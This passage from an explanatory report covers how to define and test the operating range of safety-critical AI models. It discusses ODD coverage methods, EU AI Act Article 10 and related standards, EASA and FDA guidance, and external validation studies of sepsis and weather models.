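Six conditions with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Five test flights can cover every level of every condition if the first flight sets all six conditions to their lowest level, the second sets them all to the next level, and so on. The team could then truthfully report that its tests covered the full range of each condition, even though it had tried only 5 of the 15,625 combinations.

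*Pairwise testing* is a common compromise that tests every level of each condition with every level of each other condition at least once. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, for a total of 375. Each flight covers 15 of these combinations, so the five flights above cover 75, and a well-chosen set of 25 flights can cover all 375. But those 25 flights cover only a fifth of the 2,500 possible three-condition combinations. If the model fails only when the drone is high, the light is low and the person is half hidden, pairwise tests will probably miss the failure.

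Testing every combination properly is impractical. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 cases without a failure to bring the upper bound on a failure rate down to 5%, and running 60 cases for each combination would require 937,500 in total.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose reducing the number of combinations before testing, first by merging related conditions where possible. In the drone example, height and camera angle together determine the distance to the person. At a height of 60 metres, a person directly below is 60 metres away, while a person seen at 15 degrees below horizontal is 232 metres away. Replacing height and angle with distance would leave 3,125 combinations, but it would also group people seen from above, who appear mostly as head and shoulders, with people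 seen from the side. Stefani and colleagues warn that merging can hide such differences, and recommend temporarily refining the merged condition to see whether new failures appear.

They then look for dependencies between conditions and remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety. The drone team's ban on flying high in low light removes 6 of the 25 pairs of height and light, and therefore 3,750 combinations. Unlike physically impossible combinations, these flights could still happen, so someone has to enforce the ban.

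The next step is to divide what remains into bins, with the bin size for each condition depending on how critical it is. Coverage is then

coverage = (remaining bin combinations with at least one test case) / (all remaining bin combinations),

and Stefani and colleagues accept only 100%. Any gaps form a list of tests still to run.

The study tried the method on a vertical collision-avoidance system, using 1.97 million data points from earlier work. When two aircraft are about to reach their closest point, they can come into conflict only if the difference in their altitudes is small, and aircraft that are moving apart are less critical than aircraft that are converging. Relationships like these cut the number of combinations by roughly 60%. The study didn't merge any conditions because the system has only five, so it does not test merging, the step that matters most for a large ODD.

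Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a covered bin isn't necessarily safe. A single test case without a failure covers a bin, but the upper bound on the failure rate there is still 95%.

### Boxes, hulls and densities

Separate limits on each condition describe a *box*, which includes every combination of values within those limits. Suppose the drone team tested the model only on low flights at dusk and high flights at noon. A box drawn from the lowest and highest tested values would also include high flights at dusk, which nobody tested.

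A *convex hull* is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the test points, like a rubber band around a set of pins. It can exclude untested corners, but it includes every gap between the points. If the team flew only at noon and dusk, the hull still contains the whole afternoon. It is also hard to compute when there are many conditions.

A *density estimate* measures how closely packed the test points are around each location, so it can exclude gaps between them. Somebody has to choose how near a point must be to count and how low a density is too low. Stefani and colleagues mention a related approach, drawing a sphere around every test point, which depends so heavily on the chosen radius that the calculated coverage can exceed 100%. A drone crew also needs a computer to check a density, whereas they can memorise a box.

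### Deriving the range from data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method that produces an ODD from recorded operation when experts can't write one. After removing near-duplicates, they treat each recorded condition xᵢ as an anchor and give it a *kernel*, a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Kernels are wide where anchors are close together and narrow around isolated anchors. The *affinity* of a new condition x to the ODD is

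α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and x is inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. If one anchor contributes 0.5, the affinity is 0.5. With two such anchors it is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.999.

If there are also examples of conditions outside the ODD, the method finds the one with the highest affinity and shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity. It repeats this until all these examples have a low affinity. The method sets the threshold using records that the user sets aside at the start. To reject at most 10% of legitimate conditions, it picks the affinity that about 10% of those records fall below.

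Christensen and colleagues first tested this method on artificial ODDs whose true shape they knew, using 1,000 anchors and a threshold of 0.5. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the estimated and true regions, divided by the area of the combined region. For two separate discs, the method scored 0.855 and a convex hull scored 0.488. For a banana-shaped region, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. The two methods scored about the same for a ring with a small hole.

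An ordinary density estimate ranked points slightly better than the new method in all four two-dimensional tests, but clearly worse in the five-dimensional one. The reason to use the new method is therefore its other properties, such as keeping known bad conditions outside the range. In five dimensions, the new method accepted 86% of the outside points at a threshold of 0.5, because many weak contributions add up to a high affinity. Setting the threshold from held-out records largely solved this.

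They then used records from the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set to reject 10% of legitimate records, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because the records did not cover large parts of either.

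Another test treated one region as out of bounds, where the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of the points there. The kernel method wrongly included 4.2%, and 0.55% after it was given examples from the region.

That region was only an experiment, but it shows the danger of taking a range from data. A collision-avoidance system is meant for near-collisions, which are presumably rare in records of ordinary flights, so an ODD based on such records could leave them out. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, and that unsafe conditions that appear in the records stay inside it. They also haven't tested what happens when conditions change between development and use. They recommend the method as a supplement to expert judgement.

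### Adding probabilities

None of these descriptions includes how often each combination occurs in use, and that frequency mattered in the cats and dogs example. Wiesbrock proposes a *probabilistically extended ontology*, a structured list of the things and properties that can occur, with a probability for every combination.

Thousands of such probabilities are too many to enter by hand, so the user enters how often each condition occurs, for example from weather records, and describes how the conditions are linked. A link can be a rule, such as no snow in warm weather, or a curve, such as the rise and fall of temperature over a day. An algorithm then looks for probabilities that preserve these frequencies and follow the links as closely as possible. The user can add noise if a link is loose.

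The links are necessary because separate frequencies don't show how often conditions occur together. Suppose 20% of drone flights take place in less than 100 lux and 60% go above 30 metres. If light and height are independent, 12% of flights are both dark and high, but the share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. If crews obey the ban on such flights, the share is 0%, so 20% of flights are dark and low, 20% are bright and low, and 60% are bright and high.

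Testers can draw cases from the finished model at random, or use it to reweight results they already have. Wiesbrock also gives formulas for how many random cases they need. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the number is

n = (1.645 × √(0.005 × 0.995) + 1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99))² / 0.005² ≈ 3,130.

This approach conflicts with that of Stefani and colleagues, who want every relevant combination covered, however rare. Wiesbrock objects that such test sets ignore how often each combination occurs. But random cases easily miss rare combinations. Even if all 15,625 drone combinations were equally common, 3,000 random cases would have only a 17% chance of including any particular one. It is probably best to run both kinds of test and to calculate the overall failure rate only from the random cases or from properly reweighted results.

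There is less evidence for Wiesbrock's model than for the kernel method. He uses it to generate random scenes of a simplified railway with tracks, signals, weather and two road crossings. This shows that such a model can be built and used, but he reports no results for an obstacle detector tested on these scenes. Many of the model's frequencies are placeholders, and its cars don't slow down as they approach a crossing. However, he says that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models did significantly better than choosing combinations systematically.

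### Where written ranges go wrong

Some conditions matter but no sensor can measure them. In the drone example, nobody can tell how much of a person is hidden before finding them. Werner and colleagues recommend keeping such conditions in the ODD anyway, because developers need them to collect the right training data. A runtime monitor can't check these conditions directly, so the team needs a substitute. It could restrict flights to areas with low vegetation, or state the model's sensitivity for people who are half hidden and plan searches around that figure.

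Hidden variables are harder to deal with because they are not on the list. In the table format that Werner and colleagues use, any attribute that doesn't appear is assumed to be irrelevant, and somebody has to confirm this assumption. They compare their ODD for horizontal advice with one that another group published for a similar system. The other group's ODD has only six attributes and doesn't mention the type of aircraft, so it would include a helicopter. Similarly, if all the volunteers in the drone tests wore bright jackets, a lost walker in a grey coat would still satisfy every limit in the table. To find missing attributes, Werner and colleagues suggest going through the surroundings layer by layer, consulting standards and experts, and examining datasets from similar projects.

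Another mistake is to base a limit on convenient data or an earlier study instead of the task. Werner and colleagues, for example, follow previous research in setting the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds in their ODDs, and they assume that satellite positioning has no error. Taken literally, a reaction time of zero puts every flight with a human pilot outside the range.

Stefani and colleagues limit the difference in altitude to 1,500 feet, but allow each aircraft to climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute and look ahead 60 seconds. At those rates, two aircraft can close 6,400 feet in that time. An aircraft 3,000 feet above could therefore be on a collision course and still be outside the operational design domain (ODD). Even 100% coverage of this ODD would not include such an encounter. Stefani and colleagues adapted their values to earlier simulations and say they wanted to demonstrate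 a process rather than recommend numbers.

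## What data governance guidance requires, and what it leaves open

Each limit in a written range must be supported by data. *Data governance* means the rules, roles and records for choosing, collecting, labeling, checking and maintaining those data. The main texts on it are Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, the Act's accompanying technical standards, EASA's guidance and proposed rules for aviation, and draft guidance on medical devices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of them measure data against a purpose or set of conditions that the developer has declared. They contain very few numbers, and almost none of them is legally binding as of December 2026.

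### Article 10 of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in regulated products. Article 10 covers the data used to develop these systems: *training data*, which a model learns from; *validation data*, which developers use to tune it; and *testing data*, which they keep for an independent check at the end. The FDA uses "validation" for that final check, so the term is easy to misread when moving between the two texts.

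The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, after an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. These provisions matter most here.

| Provision | What it requires of the provider | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(d) | State what the data are supposed to measure and represent | both |
| 10(2)(e) | Assess whether suitable data exist, and enough of them | mainly the range |
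| 10(2)(f) | Look for biases that may affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | both |
| 10(2)(h) | Identify data gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to address them | both |
| 10(3) | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose | both |
| 10(4) | Take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting | mainly the range |
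| 4a | Follow conditions when using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias | fairness |

Clause 2(d) is relevant to the cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Its developers used spending to represent the need for care, and a written statement of that assumption would have given a reviewer something to dispute. The statement would also help a hospital avoid using the scores outside their validated range, because it would show what they measure. However, the clause requires only formulating the assumption, not testing it.

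The word "bias" in clause 2(f) covers more than unequal treatment of groups. A set of road images with hardly any fog could endanger all road users equally, and the clause arguably covers this because it lists health and safety separately from discrimination. However, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides on aviation, places 2(f) under the ethics-based assessment, which includes the avoidance of unfair bias. An organisation that does the same should check that its safety engineers also see the results.

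Clause 2(h) covers only gaps that "prevent compliance with this Regulation". If a provider declares that a system is for adults, the absence of children from the data doesn't prevent compliance, so the clause doesn't require the provider to record it.

Paragraph 3 doesn't define "sufficiently" representative, and it allows a provider to meet the criteria with a combination of data sets. Under a literal reading, a training set that includes children and a testing set that doesn't could pass together, even though the model would not have been tested on children. The second issue of EASA's concept paper is stricter on this point, because it tells developers to pay attention to the completeness and representativeness of each of the three data sets.

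Paragraph 4 comes closest to describing a validated range. Its four kinds of setting cover a move to another country, workflow, kind of user or function, but they do not include time. A data set can therefore match a hospital's location, patients and routines and still be ten years old. Clause 2(c) mentions updating, but only as one of several data preparation steps. By contrast, EASA wants developers to state how confident they are that the data apply to the period of intended use, and the FDA, in its draft, asks when the data were acquired.

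Until July 2026, Article 10(5) also let providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and required them to delete the data afterwards. The Digital Omnibus moved this provision to Article 4a, which Article 10 now cites. Developers need such data for fairness tests, because comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing each person's ethnicity, but they don't need it for most range tests.

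The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### What the standards add

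Article 10 sets requirements for providers' data but leaves open how to show that the data meet them. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that a requirement found only in law "remains a general principle", and that standards turn it into tasks a provider can carry out. For data, these tasks include documenting the data's origin and processing, and the results of a bias analysis.

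The standard meant for Article 10 is prEN 18284, a draft on the quality and governance of data sets. It is to define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, which Article 10(3) leaves undefined. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* project page gives a starting date of 5 September 2024 and no publication date. Following a standard gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance only after the standard is finished and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

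Some of its likely content is public. Davenport (2025), who heads the working group drafting it, outlined the version of 25 June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The draft follows a data set from planning through collection and annotation to release, maintenance and retirement. Retirement matters for the validated range because someone has to decide when old data no longer represent current conditions. The draft also covers the "semantic independence" of testing data, which presumably means that test cases should differ in substance from training cases. Two photographs of the same junction taken a second apart, for example, would hardly count as different tests.

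The working group put bias into a separate standard and cross-referenced the two. This makes drafting easier, but a safety engineer who reads only the data standard may miss the part about biases that affect health. Davenport also asked for help with measures of bias and for more input on governance and the life cycle of data sets, so in mid-2025 the parts most relevant to Article 10 were far from settled. The group wasn't trying to standardise the old paragraph 5. Davenport said this was because the paragraph was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked the knowledge to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

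A second European document, CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (CEN/CLC/TR 18115, 2024), is already finished, but it is a technical report that only gives an overview of laws and standards. It helps developers find the right standard but sets no requirements for them to meet. It also relates the AI Act's terms to those of ISO/IEC 5259-2 to find where Europe needs new requirements.

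ISO/IEC 5259 is an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Its first five parts, published in 2024 and 2025, cover terminology, measures, management, processes and governance. A developer can use them now, while prEN 18284 is unfinished, but doing so gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. To measure representativeness, the developer must choose a population to compare the data with.

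ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a step short of a full international standard.) According to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body, it addresses undesired vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies" of the AI, as well as from systematic errors and random hardware errors. Many out-of-range failures are output insufficiencies, since the output is not good enough even though nothing in the car has broken. The scope statement starts with what the vehicle might do wrong, which seems better than starting with a declared purpose, because an engineer who considers how a car could hit a pedestrian in fog will soon check whether the data contain fog. The document also describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable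 risk remains.

### In aviation, the operating conditions determine the data

Article 10 applies to aviation indirectly, through rules that EASA has to write. On 10 November 2025 the agency published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 10. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA says that organisations will have to define an operational domain for each system and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent that domain. A second proposal is to connect these general rules to existing aviation regulations.

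The proposed third issue of the concept paper appeared on 3 June 2026, and EASA's consultation on it closed on 12 August. The second issue, from March 2024, sets out a detailed procedure for data, though it is guidance, not law.

Under that procedure, developers first write down the requirements for the machine-learning part, which already include monitoring whether the system is still within its ODD and detecting unfamiliar inputs. They then define the parameters of the ODD, and experts review the ranges and how the parameters depend on each other. For each parameter, the developers set requirements for the data, such as its accuracy, resolution and origin. They collect data only after these steps, and must do so "in accordance with the defined ODD". Finally, they check the data for completeness, representativeness, correctness, traceability and independence.

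Under EASA's guidance, developers start from the ODD and work out which data they need. For the drone that searches for missing people, the ODD goes down to 1 lux, so the developers need images from flights in near darkness. If they can't get enough of them, or the model does badly on them, they can raise the minimum light level. EASA explicitly allows the ODD of the machine-learning part to be narrower than the operating conditions of the whole system, so that it covers only conditions in which the model performs as required. Under Article 10, the developers would start from a purpose, such as "finding missing people in open country", and would have to work out for themselves that light matters.

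*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the third issue, reports that the new text treats the ODD as a proxy for traceability. Engineers can trace the behavior of conventional software to a written requirement. They can't do this for a neural network, but they can show that an output occurred under declared and tested conditions.

EASA says that experts must assess the completeness of the data case by case and with several methods, because reliable information about what happens in the ODD, and how often, is hard to get. Simple statistics on altitude or brightness may not be enough for images, since nobody can list every possible background. EASA also warns about data from a single source and about errors that people introduce when they remove supposed outliers. The second warning is particularly relevant to the operating range, because a test cannot show how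 a model handles blur if someone deleted the blurred pictures beforehand.

### How close a match is close enough?

The second issue of the concept paper suggests several statistical tests for representativeness but sets no pass mark. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, try to supply one. They define a target distribution for each parameter of the ODD. They base it on real-world data if they can, and otherwise on simulations, a physics-based assumption or expert knowledge, in that order of preference. If none of these is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. They then measure how far the dataset's distribution is from the target.

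One test EASA suggests, the chi-squared test, sorts the data into bins and compares the number of records in each with the expected number. Stefani and colleagues found it unsuitable for large data sets. For example, suppose an aircraft should be climbing in 50% of records and is climbing in 51%. With 1,000 records, chi-squared is 0.4, far below the usual cut-off of 3.84, and the data pass. With 100,000 records, it is 40, and the data fail. The difference is equally harmless in both cases, but the larger sample makes it detectable.

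Stefani and colleagues therefore use two other measures. One is *Cramér's V*, which adjusts chi-squared for sample size. The other is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the target share of bin x, Q(x) is its share in the data, and D is zero for a perfect match. In the example above, D is about 0.0002 for either number of records. They suggest calling values below 0.05 excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 good, and 0.5 or more a failure. These bands are their own engineering guidance, and no regulator has adopted them.

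A dataset can score well on this scale and still have a dangerous gap. Suppose that 1% of a drone's flights take place in snow and the data contain no snow. The formula would give infinity, so Stefani and colleagues assign each empty bin a share of one in a million. D is then 0.08, which is "good". If snow made up 5% of flights, D would be 0.49, just short of a failure. D also depends on the arbitrary share assigned to empty bins. If that share were one in a thousand, the 1% case would score 0.01, which is "excellent". Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and use a single value for all parameters.

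The first step of their procedure also looks at each parameter separately, so it has the same weakness as separate limits. The second step, which checks coverage of combinations of conditions, should catch the missing snow. The example shows why Article 10(3) needs both "representative" and "complete". A data set can be nearly representative of ordinary use and still contain nothing from the conditions in which the model is most likely to fail.

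### The FDA's draft on medical devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft, dated 7 January 2025, that recommends what manufacturers should submit when they ask to sell a device that contains AI. The agency planned to issue a final version in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September 2026, but *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts it on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels. A final version would still be a recommendation, because FDA guidance generally isn't binding. The details below come from the draft.

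The draft is more specific than Article 10 about where test data should come from. In general, test data should come from different clinical sites than the development data, and the model's developers shouldn't have access to the test data. This is stricter than EASA's minimum for safety-related systems, which is that the test set shares no data points with the other sets. That minimum allows scans from the same machine to appear in both the development and test sets, so a model that has learned the machine's quirks will do well on both.

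Confounding is the main reason to test on data from other sites. If all the photographs of melanoma in a data set show a ruler and the others don't, a model can do well by detecting rulers. Test data with the same pattern won't reveal this. Data from a new site can expose the problem even if nobody suspected the ruler, whereas a written list of conditions helps only with those somebody thought of.

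The FDA says that relying on one site is generally inappropriate, and that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. This is one of the few numbers in any of these documents. Suppose a model fails at 20% of hospitals, perhaps because they use a different scanner. If the manufacturer picks three hospitals at random, there is about a 51% chance (0.8³) that it will miss all the hospitals where the model fails. It would take 14 hospitals to reduce that chance below 5%. Deliberately choosing different kinds of hospital should do better than picking at random, and the FDA suggests combining large academic hospitals with community ones. Even so, results from three sites are weak evidence of how the model will perform in settings unlike them.

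Other recommendations help define the range, although the FDA presents some of them as measures against bias. Manufacturers should report results by site and equipment as well as by age, sex and race, so the same table can be used to test both range and fairness. They should explain any differences between the development and test data. They should process test data only in ways that represent the data the model will receive in use, which rules out deleting blurred images unless the finished device also rejects them. If they use data from abroad, they should explain how patients and medical practice there compare with those in the United States.

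Under the draft, manufacturers should also describe the limitations of each data set to the FDA and use the labelling to tell users about all known limitations of the device, including those too minor for a formal warning. In the FDA's example, the training data include only a few patients with a rare form of a disease, and a doctor would benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that diagnosis.

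### One failure under each document

The sepsis alarm from the earlier example performed much worse on a children's ward than in adults. One phrase in the manufacturer's declaration mostly determines what each document would have required beforehand. The table assumes that the alarm counts as high-risk under the AI Act, that the Act's duties already apply, and that the manufacturer follows the drafts and voluntary standards.

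| Document | Declared for "hospital inpatients" | Declared for "adult inpatients" |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Data that represent children as well as adults | Data on adults; no duty to record that children are missing |
| prEN 18284 (draft) | Metrics of representativeness and completeness that should reveal the missing children | The same metrics, with adults as the reference |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18115 | Nothing, as it is an overview | Nothing |
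| ISO/IEC 5259 | Data quality measures and a process for using them | The same, for data on adults |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Nothing, as it covers road vehicles | Nothing |
| EASA's concept paper (by analogy) | Age as an ODD parameter, with data for all ages | Age limited to 18 and over, with a requirement to monitor the limit |
| FDA draft | Test data that include children, and results by age | A description of the data's limitations, and known limitations in the labelling |

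The middle column shows that most of the documents would have exposed the problem before the alarm reached a child. The right-hand column is less reassuring, because a manufacturer could satisfy Article 10 with data on adults alone, and a hospital could then install the alarm on the children's ward. Only the guidance in the EASA and FDA rows would give the hospital something specific to act on.

### Can rules about data prevent use beyond the declared purpose?

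Data governance requirements cannot by themselves prevent a model from being used outside its validated range. They apply to the developer, take the declared purpose as given, and mostly involve work that ends before anyone uses the system. The hospital that moved the alarm made its own decision, which no data set could have prevented. Worse, a developer can close a gap in the data by narrowing the declared purpose instead of collecting more data. Once the alarm is officially for adults, the lack of data on children no longer counts as a gap. In the X-ray example, only the purpose changed, so even a perfect audit of the data would have found no problem.

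The AI Act makes it somewhat harder to narrow a system's intended purpose only on paper, because its definition of that purpose includes what the provider says in advertising and sales material. A provider can't limit the alarm to adults in the manual and then market it to children's hospitals. Article 9 also requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, although Article 10 doesn't require data about it. Other articles cover instructions for use and users who change the purpose.

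The better argument for data governance is that later controls depend on its records. Software can block use on patients under 18 only if someone has recorded that the evidence starts at 18. A monitor that detects unfamiliar patients must compare them with the original data or a summary of it. A hospital extending the alarm to children needs to know which tests are missing, and an investigator needs to know what the evidence covered. Without these records, the alarm still produces a score for every child, and the nurse reading it has no particular reason to doubt it.

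Records are necessary for many controls but not sufficient, because they must also reach the person who makes the decision and lead to some action. Crater's limits were known before the loss of Columbia, but the analysts used it anyway.

The argument also has a gap, because clause 2(h) doesn't require records about conditions outside the declared purpose, and those records are the most useful for controlling out-of-range use. Developers would have to go further than Article 10 and record data gaps by condition, whether or not they affect compliance. In its September 2026 summary for aviation authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants "What should the system not be used for?" For the sepsis alarm, a useful answer would be that no data set included anyone under 18 and that performance in children is unknown. "Not intended for children" is weaker, because a hospital could take it for a legal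 formality. The developer can write the fuller answer in a minute while the data are at hand, whereas a hospital may be unable to find out later.

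## How to test where a model stops working

A test reveals a failure only if its data differ from the training data in the way that causes the failure. Five common designs move progressively further from the training data: a random held-out set, a later time period, a new site, extremes that developers keep out of training, and stress tests that make one condition harder until the model fails. The later designs take more resources, but they don't replace the earlier ones.

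### Random and later test sets

In a random held-out test, developers shuffle their data, set part of it aside (often a fifth) and train the model on the rest. The result estimates how well the model will do on new cases from the same source, and shows whether it has merely memorised its training cases. The test cannot reveal a problem that both parts of the data share, such as the rulers in the melanoma photographs.

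A random split can even overstate performance inside the range. If one X-ray of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. Weather data have the same problem because the atmosphere at noon closely resembles that six hours later. Developers should split the data by patient or storm rather than by image or hour.

Testing on data from a later period avoids some of this overlap and also shows whether the model still works after changes since training, such as new equipment or a warmer climate. But it can't show the effect of changes that haven't happened yet, and data from a year with few violent storms provide little evidence of how the model performs in them. Medical models are also harder to test once a hospital starts using them, because staff react to a model's output and their reactions enter the records that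 testers later use to judge it.

### New sites and the Epic sepsis model

*External validation* means testing a model on data from places, times or populations not included in the data used to build it. A well-known case involves a sepsis prediction model that Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 of their own adult patients (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. They measured the *AUC*, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They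 found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%) and flagged 18% of all stays.

Other hospitals got very different results. External validations of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The poor results may be partly because the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

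Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on.

| Health system | AUC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
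|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The new version outperformed the old one on every measure at every site when the old one was run silently on the same patients. The old version's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, compared with 95 organisations (731 hospitals) using the new one.

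The thresholds matter as much as the AUCs. A hospital that resembles Michigan but uses Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, even though the model ranks patients fairly well there. The last column shows a gap in the validated range. In the first hour, the model gives no reliable score without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. At Michigan, the AUC of 0.82 therefore excludes these patients, who made up nearly a third of all sepsis cases.

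All four systems had fine-tuned the model on their own records before using it, so the study tests locally adapted copies on later patients. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how the model performs without fine-tuning. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to do both, so some alerts could be counted as correct partly because of the care they prompted. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

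Testing a model at a new site can show that it performs differently there, but seldom shows why. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse at the two systems made up only of large referral hospitals. Those hospitals also had more complex patients and longer stays, and four sites are too few to tell which of these factors explains the difference. Testing at a new site also can't reveal much about events too rare to have occurred there.

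### Taking the strongest storms out of the training data

Developers can test how a model handles rare events by removing the most extreme cases from its training data, so that they fall outside its training range, and then testing it on such cases. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

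Researchers trained a model on several versions of global weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version was complete. Another left out every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so the researchers made a control version by removing a quarter at random while keeping the strong storms. If the model failed only when trained without the strong storms, the smaller amount of data could not be the reason.

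The test covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The models trained on the complete data and on the control data forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. The model trained without strong tropical storms forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while the real storms fell below 970. If a forecast began after a storm had passed the 988-hectopascal limit, this model predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that anything was wrong.

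Yet this model scored about as well as the others on ordinary weather, on weaker cyclones, and on the paths of strong cyclones. Global accuracy alone would have given no reason to prefer one model to another.

The reduced training data still contained storms with very low pressure outside the tropics, but these didn't help the model, presumably because different physical processes drive them. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the model partly made up for the gap with storms from other regions. In the western Pacific, it matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 storms. So a storm with no precedent in its own region may still be within a model's range if its training data includes similar storms from another ocean.

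This kind of test can't locate the deployed model's own limit, because it examines a retrained copy with a gap that the testers made in the training data. The deployed model has seen the strong storms, and its gap lies somewhere beyond them. The test does show how this kind of model behaves outside its training data. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the problem, but they tested only FourCastNet, which is now an old design, and only on tropical cyclones.

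Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't universal. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model whose developers excluded 96 extreme rainstorms, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data. Given the initial rainfall of each excluded storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, StormGen generated storms well beyond the limit of that data. This task is easier than Sun's because the instruction specified an extreme storm, while a forecasting model has to predict one from the weather.

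### Record-breaking weather and the choice of score

Natural extremes beyond anything in the training data can also be used to test the actual model without retraining it. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately. The paper compares AI models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

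Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES, but for record-breaking temperatures HRES was better than every AI model at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. The models behaved as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

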